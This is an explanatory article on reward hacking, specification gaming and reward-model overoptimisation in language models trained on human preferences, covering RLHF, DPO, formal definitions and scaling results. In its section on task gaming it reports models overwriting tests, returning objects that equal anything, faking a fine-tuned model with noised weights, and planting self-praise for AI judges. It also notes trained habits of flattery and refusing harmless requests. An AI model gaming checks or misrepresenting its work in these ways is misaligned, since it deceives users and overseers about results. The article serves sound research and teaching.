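# Reward hacking and learning what raters prefer in preference-trained language models

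## How models are trained on human preferences

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, after the model has learned to continue text from a very large collection of writing and, usually, to imitate sample answers that people wrote. Developers show people two or more of the model's answers to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Models trained this way follow instructions better, but they also tend to flatter their users, pad their answers, refuse harmless requests and write in one uniform style.

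Researchers often attribute these habits to reward hacking, which roughly means scoring well on the measure that training optimises while doing badly on what that measure stands for. This explains some cases, but in others the model has learned quite accurately what raters reward, and the problem is what the developers asked for.

A single answer can be consistent with both reward hacking and learning what raters prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, includes the model's reply to a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues note that the pumpkin would probably explode. The reply cites too many unpredictable factors, lists several of them (including what the pumpkin is made of) and gives outcomes ranging from a pumpkin knocked to the ground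 to one blown to pieces. It is long, agreeable and hard to fault, but it barely answers the question. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told the people comparing answers to reward "epistemic humility". Those people may then have favoured answers that hedge, and the reward model would have learned that preference.

If the raters really would have chosen InstructGPT's cautious reply over "it would explode", training worked as designed and someone should rewrite the raters' instructions. But perhaps the raters rewarded caution only on questions that were actually in doubt, and the scoring model rewarded it on every question. In that case, training rewarded InstructGPT for something that nobody had endorsed. The reply is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes some knowledge of the steps between the raters' comparisons and the reply.

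### From comparisons to a score

The people who compare answers, here called raters, may be paid annotators or ordinary users. For InstructGPT, they were about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. OpenAI asked them to rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yielded between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Comparing answers is much easier than writing an ideal answer, and for qualities such as tone or tact there may be no single right answer.

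*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method for statisticians, gives a typical comparison. Two models were asked whether they knew who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer, which was the better one. But only the preference was recorded, so nobody can tell from this pair alone whether the answer won because of the correct name or the courteous caveat.

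To turn such choices into something a computer can optimise, developers fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a number. It is usually a language model whose final output layer the developers have replaced with one that produces a single score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

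P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean an even split. A lead of 1 point means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points about 88%. Only differences count: adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score has no meaning on its own.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair of responses, the loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the model's scores for the winner and the loser. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the winner 1 point higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point lower. Ouyang and colleagues split raters into five groups and tested how well reward models predicted the choices of a group left out of training. The models were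 right 69.6% of the time for those raters and 72.4% of the time for the raters who supplied their training data. Two raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

The formula assumes that all raters share one hidden scale of quality and that their disagreements are noise around a common opinion. Liu and colleagues point out that raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the scores.

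### Optimising against the score

In the last step, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each change to the model small. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

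Maximising the score alone would be risky, because the reward model has learned from a limited set of answers and may be badly wrong about unfamiliar ones. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before this step. The quantity to maximise becomes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π produces. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. With β = 0.5, an answer that is ten times more likely under π than under π_ref has 0.5 × log 10, or about 1.15 points, subtracted from its reward. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is meant to keep the model near the answers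 on which the reward model is accurate and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The ideal trained model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose two answers start out equally likely, their scores differ by 1, and β = 0.5. The better-scored answer gains a factor of exp(1/0.5) = exp(2), about 7.39, over the other, so its probability becomes 7.39/8.39, or 88%. At that point, the two answers are worth the same after accounting for the penalty for moving away from the reference model (about 0.72 points each, if the raw scores are 1 and 0), so moving further would gain nothing. The result also depends on the starting probabilities.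 If the better-scored answer had started at 10% instead of 50%, it would have ended at 45%.

Combining the same calculation with the Bradley–Terry formula shows that a small β can turn a moderate majority preference into a near-certain choice, even when the reward model makes no errors. Under the formula, a reward difference of 1 means that raters split 73 to 27. With β = 1, the ideal model would produce the two answers in the same proportion. With β = 0.5, it would produce them 88 to 12, and with β = 0.1, it would produce the less popular answer about once in 22,000 tries.

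Nobody computes the solution directly, because rescaling would require summing over every possible answer. PPO approximates it by trial and error, and how close it gets varies from run to run.

### Best-of-N and direct preference optimisation

A reward model can also steer answers without any change to the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N answers from the reference model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Researchers like the method because a single number, N, controls how strongly the system selects for the score. Like reinforcement learning, it can favor bad answers that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose that one answer in a hundred has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every answer without the flaw. The system then returns a flawed answer 1% of the time when N is 1, nearly 10% of the time when N is 10, and 63%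 of the time when N is 100.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes the other way and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the closed-form solution and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor that nobody can compute. It depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of one answer from that of another, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only that difference. Substituting gives a loss that refers to nothing except the language model and its reference:

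−log σ( β · log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. If the model has doubled the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser, then with DPO's β parameter set to 0.5, the predicted probability that raters choose the winner is two in three.

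DPO needs no sampling during training, and in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO. It still has the scoring problem, because the language model is itself an implicit reward model ("secretly a reward model", in the paper's subtitle), learned from the same finite set of comparisons under the same assumption of a single shared scale.

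### The chain from intention to trained model

Developers' intentions pass through several steps before they shape what a model does, and each step can lose or add something. The sequence goes from the developers' intention to the instructions for raters, the raters' informed verdict (what they would choose with enough time, information and expertise), the verdict they actually give, the reward model, and finally the trained model.

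- From intention to instructions: the written guidance may omit what the developers want, or ask for something else.
- From instructions to informed verdict: careful and knowledgeable raters may still bring tastes and values of their own that the developers don't share.
- From informed verdict to actual verdict: a rater who is short of time or expertise may pick an answer that he or she would reject after checking it.
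- From actual verdict to reward model: the reward model may give credit for a feature that merely tended to accompany winning answers.
- From reward model to trained model: optimisation may seek out the very answers that the reward model overrates, to the point where real quality falls while the score still climbs (overoptimisation).

With DPO the reward model and the trained model are one network, though the errors of both kinds remain possible.

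When raters labelled InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The training labels therefore reflected a priority that the developers did not ultimately hold. Raters could not see where an answer would appear or who would use it, and to save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model reflects the preferences of a particular group of mostly English-speaking contractors, who were paid to follow OpenAI researchers' instructions on prompts from OpenAI's customers.

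### Mixed rewards in 2025 and 2026

Few large laboratories now rely on human comparisons alone. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) distinguish trained reward models, fixed rules that check an answer (for instance, against the known solution to a mathematics problem), and AI judges, which are language models instructed to grade. They call all three proxy rewards because each stands in for a true reward that nobody can measure directly.

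*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a mixture of scoring methods. Rules or test cases score tasks with checkable results. For other tasks, DeepSeek has replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with the language model itself. The model grades answers against rubrics (written lists of criteria), using only a small set of human annotations. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had already reported that such checklists trained models better than a judge's overall rating on a numerical scale.

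*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses no human preference labels. One language model writes a weighted rubric for each prompt before training starts. Another marks each criterion as met, partly met or unmet, and separately scores the whole answer out of ten. Small programs check hard constraints such as length, and the reward is a weighted average of the three results. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) instead uses human preferences to train the model that writes the rubrics, rewarding it when its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected.

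Developers can read and correct the criteria in a written rubric, which they can't do with the comparisons used to train an ordinary reward model. But according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), using a rubric depends strongly on the quality of the verifier. An AI judge that replaces a human rater can also misjudge responses. Some recent projects have also dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, because it slows training and may not improve results. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty when using a reward model or an AI judge invites reward hacking.

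## What reward hacking and specification gaming mean

Researchers were writing about reward hacking in robots and game-playing programs before chatbots learned from human comparisons. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an influential early account, uses the term for cases where a designer's objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, which can close its eyes if it earns reward whenever it sees no mess, or make more messes if it earns reward for each one it cleans up.

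Amodei and colleagues list six sources of the problem:

- The system may see only part of the state of affairs it should bring about.
- A complicated system contains more bugs to exploit.
- A reward that a neural network has learned may be absurdly high for some unusual inputs.
- A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions may stop tracking it under strong optimisation, which economists call Goodhart's law. A robot that earns reward for using bleach, because bleach use normally rises with cleaning, may pour the bleach down the drain.
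- A reward may feed on itself, as when an advertising system prints popular adverts in larger type and so makes them more popular.
- The system may get at the sensor or circuit that computes its reward and set the value itself ("wireheading").

Amodei and colleagues separate reward hacking from two other kinds of accident. In one, the system has the right objective but errs because its data were poor or its situation was new. In the other, the designers could recognise good work, but checking it is too demanding to do often. In the paper's example of an office-cleaning robot, the thorough test is how happy the user would be after examining the result for a few hours, and the quick test is whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. In preference training, a rater's hurried choice is the quick test and an informed verdict is the thorough one. So on the 2016 classification, an answer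 that pleases hurried raters is mainly a problem of oversight, although Amodei and colleagues add that relying on quick tests makes reward hacking worse.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. The game's scoring worked as designed, so the behaviour was a failure only because OpenAI wanted the agent to race.

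*Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), named the wider phenomenon and defined it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, and they point out that when an algorithm finds such a solution, it is a good sign for someone testing algorithms. Many writers now use reward hacking and specification gaming as synonyms.

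Experimenters who build a toy world can write down what they really want as a performance function and hide it from the agent, but nobody has such a function for a chatbot's answers. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses hidden performance functions in a set of small test environments. It defines a specification problem as one where the hidden function differs from the reward the agent sees, and a robustness problem as one where the two are the same but the agent still fails.

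Goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering are related to reward hacking but describe different faults. In goal misgeneralisation, a system trained on a correct reward learns a goal that happened to match the intended one during training, and pursues it where the two differ. In reward tampering, a system corrupts the process that produces its reward, for example by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the score. The terms are used loosely, however, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the "synonymous or closely related concepts".

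### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, present what they describe as the first formal definition. It concerns pairs of rewards rather than behaviour. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions; for a language model, it is the set of probabilities with which the model gives each possible answer. J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

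J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. Suppose the owner asks only for the attic and bedroom, which makes the proxy [1, 1, 0], or only for the attic, which makes it [1, 0, 0]. The robot has eight possible policies:

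| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| all three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With the proxy [1, 1, 0], no change that raises the proxy reward lowers the true reward, though the true reward may stay the same, as when the robot switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable with respect to the true reward, because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. Roughly, a designer can leave things out of the proxy without making it hackable as long as their combined value is no greater than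 that of the least valuable thing the proxy includes.

Similarly, whether a proxy can ignore differences in the rooms' values without being hackable depends on how large those differences are. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values each at 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

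Maximising an unhackable proxy may still fail to maximise the true reward. A robot that maximises the proxy [1, 1, 0] gains nothing by cleaning the kitchen, so it may stop at a true reward of 2 when 3 was possible.

The safe proxy also stops being safe once the robot may act at random. Suppose it goes from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, and that only half of the time. The proxy [1, 1, 0] rises from 0 to 0.5, and the true reward falls from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. They consider environments with finitely many states and actions, and all stationary stochastic policies, meaning those whose probabilities of acting depend only on the current state. Over that whole set, a pair of rewards is unhackable in exactly two situations: either both rewards rank all policies in the same order, or at least one of them is trivial, giving every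 policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only the case of a constant reward.)

The reason is that J is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Small changes to a policy can shift these frequencies in any feasible direction, and unless the two rewards increase in the same direction, some shift will raise one and lower the other. The same is true if we consider only policies that come close to the best attainable reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues show that every reward has at least one unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, provided the policies on the list behave differently.

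Language models choose their words by probability, and training shifts those probabilities gradually, so the result for finite lists of policies does not apply to them. If a single reward can express the raters' verdicts, any useful reward model that ranks policies differently from that reward is hackable with respect to it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment.

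Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", so a trained model hasn't necessarily hacked its reward. They also concede that their definition may be too strict, because it counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change in the process.

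### Falling below a base policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) try to describe actual reward hacking rather than its possibility. They argue that a definition has to exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies for the true reward. A system trained on the negative of the true reward will behave terribly, but not because it found a loophole. The definition also needs a threshold for how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking.

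They take both from a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour before optimisation. A reward R̃ counts as a proxy for the true reward R if the two correlate over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

average of [(R̃ − mean of R̃)/σ_R̃] × [(R − mean of R)/σ_R] = r, with r > 0.

The averages and the standard deviations σ all come from the base policy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did:

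J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence a larger number of human drivers. The true reward was the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. Under normal driving, the two rise and fall together. Self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone behind the blocking cars waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,400.

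For language models, the natural base policy is the reference model. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, the reference model scored 16.37 on the true reward, while a model trained on the proxy with no penalty for moving away from the reference model scored 9.16. A model trained with the usual KL penalty scored 16.81, and one trained with a χ² penalty, which is far larger for answers that the reference model would almost never give, scored 16.94. The "true reward" was itself another reward model, larger and more robust than the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it directly because they found that, with enough optimisation, a model could hack it too.

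They also discuss optimisation that produces "mediocre but not obviously bad" output. They would not necessarily call this reward hacking, even if much better output was possible, so bland writing may not count as reward hacking in their sense.

Whether a model counts as reward hacking can depend entirely on the threshold used. Suppose that a model's true quality starts at 5, rises to 7 during training and then falls to 6, while its proxy reward rises throughout. The best attainable quality is 8. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the fall from 7 to 6 is the kind of change that makes a pair of proxy and true rewards hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call the final model a reward hacker, because 6 is still above 5. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, apply a stricter test to the reward itself.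 They call a proxy misspecified if the best policy for the proxy falls short of the best policy for the true reward. If the best policy for the proxy has a true quality of 6, the proxy fails this test because 6 is 2 points below the attainable 8.

### Cheating on a task in the prompt

People also use "reward hacking" without making any claim about training. The LessWrong post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates the two uses. In misspecified-reward exploitation, reinforcement learning has taught a model a strategy that scores well but that the developers would have preferred not to reward. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task given in its prompt.

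Most of the post's examples of task gaming come from programming. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked models to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) without changing what the script did. After several failed attempts, OpenAI's o1-preview changed the script to copy the reference model and add random noise to the weights, so that the result would look fine-tuned. Other models have overwritten the tests that their code had to pass, or written in the answers that faulty tests expected. Another trick is to return an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with. Outside programming, a model that knew an AI judge would grade its text might insert a sentence stating that the response deserves a high score.

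The same behaviour often belongs under both headings, because training rewarded a model for cheating on its tests. But each can occur without the other. A model may learn to flatter users, or to overuse the word "genuinely", because its reward model favours these habits more than the developers intended, and neither habit involves cheating on a task. Conversely, researchers have produced task gaming with entirely correct training labels, and also by training a model on documents about reward hacking. The post also suggests, as speculation, that sound training may have made models so persistent that they cheat when honest attempts fail.

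Misspecified-reward exploitation means exploiting a training reward in ways the developers didn't want, while task gaming means exploiting a test or criterion that the model knows about in ways the user didn't want. An observer can recognise task gaming from a transcript, but diagnosing misspecified-reward exploitation also requires knowing what reward the model trained on and what reward the developers would have wanted. To show how readers could confuse the two, the post cites a study that introduces specification gaming with examples from training, then demonstrates it by showing that language models cheat at chess. The post finds nothing wrong with the study, but a reader could easily mistake the result for a finding about how developers had trained those models, which the study did not examine. The post recommends keeping "reward hacking" for the exploitation of a training reward.

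### Naming the true reward

All of these definitions compare the proxy with a true reward, but papers differ on what the true reward is. Wang and colleagues define it as what the developers actually want, written r\*, and count long-windedness and flattery as reward hacking. They measure the "proxy gap" as r\* − r̃, where r̃ is the score used in training, but this subtraction needs care because only the differences between a reward model's scores have meaning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat people's preferences as evidence of the true reward and use them to correct a reward that a designer wrote by hand, whereas Krakovna and colleagues treat human feedback as a possible source of error.

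Preference training makes this hard to avoid because it contains at least two gaps, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy distinguishes in a passage quoted by Willison (2024). First, what looks good to humans is only a proxy for actually solving the problem. Second, a model that trains for too long learns to answer in ways that game the reward model. In *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Lilian Weng names the three levels that these gaps separate: the oracle reward is what we truly want from the model, the human reward is what people's judgements express in practice, and the proxy reward is the reward model's score.

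An example from Krakovna and colleagues shows that whether a behavior counts as reward hacking depends on the level at which the true reward is defined. People were judging a simulated robot hand as it tried to grasp an object, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to have succeeded. This is reward hacking if the true reward is what people would have said after seeing the scene from another side, but not if it is the approval they actually gave.

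Suppose raters preferred InstructGPT's evasive answer about the pumpkin because their instructions told them to reward humility, and would still have preferred it after studying the physics. Then the model gave raters what they wanted even on reflection, and its answer is a hack only if the true reward favors the plain answer that the developers may have wanted.

Weng's oracle reward combines what raters would choose if they were well informed with what developers intend. The pumpkin case shows that these can differ, and keeping them separate gives three comparisons.

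1. The reward model against the raters' fresh verdict. Raters compare the trained model's answers with others, under the same conditions as before, and researchers check whether the reward model's scores predict their choices. The verdicts have to be fresh because the reward model learned from the old ones, and optimisation may since have led the model to answers unlike any that raters had seen. A single disagreement means little, since raters often disagree even with each other. A pattern counts for more, such as scores that go on rising while raters' approval falls.
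2. The raters' verdict against their informed verdict. The same raters judge again with more time, better sources or expert help. Researchers can only approximate this, since no amount of checking makes a rater fully informed.
3. The informed verdict against the developers' intention. Here the evidence is whatever the developers have written down or said, including instructions to raters and published standards for the model's behaviour. OpenAI's order to put helpfulness first during training and truthfulness first during evaluation is evidence of this kind.

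If only one of these pairs disagrees, the choice of true reward determines whether the result can count as reward hacking:

| True reward | Reward model differs from raters' fresh verdict | Raters' verdict differs from their informed verdict | Informed verdict differs from developers' intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' verdict | yes | no | no |
| Raters' informed verdict | yes | yes | no |
| Developers' intention | yes | yes | yes |

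The definitions of Krakovna and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues belong in the bottom row, because they measure behaviour against what designers or developers want. Misspecified-reward exploitation also belongs there if training reinforced the behaviour. The definitions of Skalse and colleagues and of Laidlaw and colleagues fit any row, because they work with any true reward. Under both, a change that raises the proxy must also lower the true reward, and for Laidlaw and colleagues the result must be worse than the base policy. Task gaming does not belong in the table, because a model can cheat on a user's task regardless of what its training rewarded. The comparisons also do not depend on whether a model aims at a high score.

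Real cases may involve several mismatches at once, and these can cancel out. For example, if raters overvalue confidence but the reward model underestimates how much they value it, the trained model may end up closer to what the developers wanted than if the reward model had captured the raters' preferences perfectly.

Only a gap between the reward model and the raters can count as hacking in every row. When the raters' informed verdict differs from what the developers intended, "specification problem" is the more precise term, because the raters would stand by their choices and the model has learned those choices correctly. The middle column is the most contested because raters who miss an error have in a sense been fooled, but the reward model has still predicted their choices accurately.

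### Whether there is a true reward at all

The literature gives some support to the objection that no fact settles what the true reward is, so that calling something reward hacking merely expresses disapproval. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block on a spectrum with Move 37, which surprised Go experts and proved pivotal in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Both are unexpected ways of meeting a goal, and Krakovna and colleagues write that there is no objective way to tell the undesirable kind from the desirable. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* defines its terms only "to the extent that" a true reward can be well-defined. Skalse and colleagues note that some scholars reject the assumption that rewards can encode human values at all.

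Designers' intentions are also incomplete. Krakovna and colleagues observe that designers often rely on assumptions about details that never occurred to them. A company's employees may want different things from its model, and some may discover what they want only after seeing what the model does. OpenAI could easily tell that a boat going in circles wasn't racing, but it is much less obvious whether a chatbot should hedge about a pumpkin.

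The objection's strength depends on the comparison. It barely affects the comparison between a reward model and raters' fresh verdicts, because researchers can collect those verdicts without deciding whether raters are right, and can report the split if raters disagree. The informed verdict is hypothetical but not arbitrary, since most people who see the robot hand from a second camera will agree that it is holding nothing. The objection is strongest against the comparison between the informed verdict and developers' intention. If developers have not said what they want, there may not yet be an intention to compare the verdict with, and calling the model's behavior reward hacking is then a proposal about what the model should do.

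A system can also change the preferences that raters' verdicts express. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that earns reward for satisfying its users. It could do this by giving good directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach, and they see no clear line between satisfying a preference and changing it. Similarly, if people who use a chatbot every day come to like the way it writes, their new verdicts will agree with the reward model partly because the chatbot has shaped their taste. Researchers could look for this effect by also asking people who have rarely used a chatbot.

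## Scores that keep rising after raters stop approving

Before it built InstructGPT, OpenAI had seen a reward model's scores diverge from raters' preferences. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), using the method that OpenAI later applied to InstructGPT. To test how far they could trust the reward model, they trained a series of models against an early version of it, each with a different KL penalty. Raters then compared these models' summaries with ones by the posts' original writers. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, raters approved of the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with raters' preferences.

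The samples from a heavily optimised model, at a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point, are plainly bad. One Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The model's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent use much the same template, including the misspellings. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

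Tests of other reward models in the same project suggest how such a template could arise. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, but one forum is only for embarrassing stories. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of those stories, a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the version with the misplaced question higher about two times in three. A model with 6.7 billion parameters did so only a quarter of the time, but it scored a post's title repeated twice above the title alone in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

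The evidence of hacking is that raters' approval of the heavily optimised models fell while the models' scores rose. Falling agreement between a reward model and raters is not enough to show it. The larger reward model matched raters' choices on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from a model that had only imitated human summaries, and on 62.3% of pairs from the project's final, moderately optimised model. Raters' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, perhaps because the final model's summaries were harder to tell apart.

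### A large reward model in place of the raters

Tracing this decline precisely would take many human comparisons, because the differences are small and every point on the curve needs its own set. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the winner. Gao and colleagues then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. The gold model is larger than the proxies to reflect that human preferences are presumably too complex for any reward model to capture fully.

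They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO, and had the gold model score the answers. This setup can produce as many new gold scores as the available compute allows. The scores are in standard deviations, with the reference model's average set to zero.

In every case, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold scores well:

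best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the reference model. The coefficient a describes how much early optimisation helps, and b describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts the gain. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of samples.

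Suppose, as an invented example, that a = 0.6 and b = 0.15 for best-of-N. The slope of the curve is 0.6 − 0.3d, which reaches zero at d = 2:

| d | KL divergence | N | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing the best of 6 answers already gives three quarters of the possible gain, and choosing the best of 22,000 gives no more, despite requiring several thousand times as many answers. Between d = 2 and d = 4, the model gets worse but remains better than the reference model, so it would not yet count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

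The reinforcement learning curve bends more gently because ln d grows more slowly than d. It peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b·d. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the gold score peaks at 0.82 when d = 2.72, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 7.4. The formula can't be right very close to the reference model, since it implies an infinitely steep slope there.

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. But they settled on the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores.

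### Model size, distance and the KL penalty

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks and smaller values of b. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies hardly did better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not improve the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

The size of the language model had little effect on over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They compared only these two sizes, so this is thin evidence about much larger models.

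Reinforcement learning moves much further from the reference model than best-of-N does for the same gain. Stiennon and colleagues had found that, at a given average reward, human raters judged summaries from the two methods to be of similar quality, even though PPO had moved further from the reference model. KL divergence, which measures this distance, is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised.

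Gao and colleagues found that models trained with and without a KL penalty reached the same gold score at a given divergence, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a model trained without the penalty ended up far worse than one trained with it. The two results are compatible because a penalty can keep a model from passing the peak gold score without raising that peak. Gao and colleagues caution that their finding may depend on their training settings.

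### Why high scores select for errors

A reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an error, so picking the highest-scoring answer favours overrated answers as well as good ones. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of Goodhart's law, and Gao and colleagues applied them to reward models.

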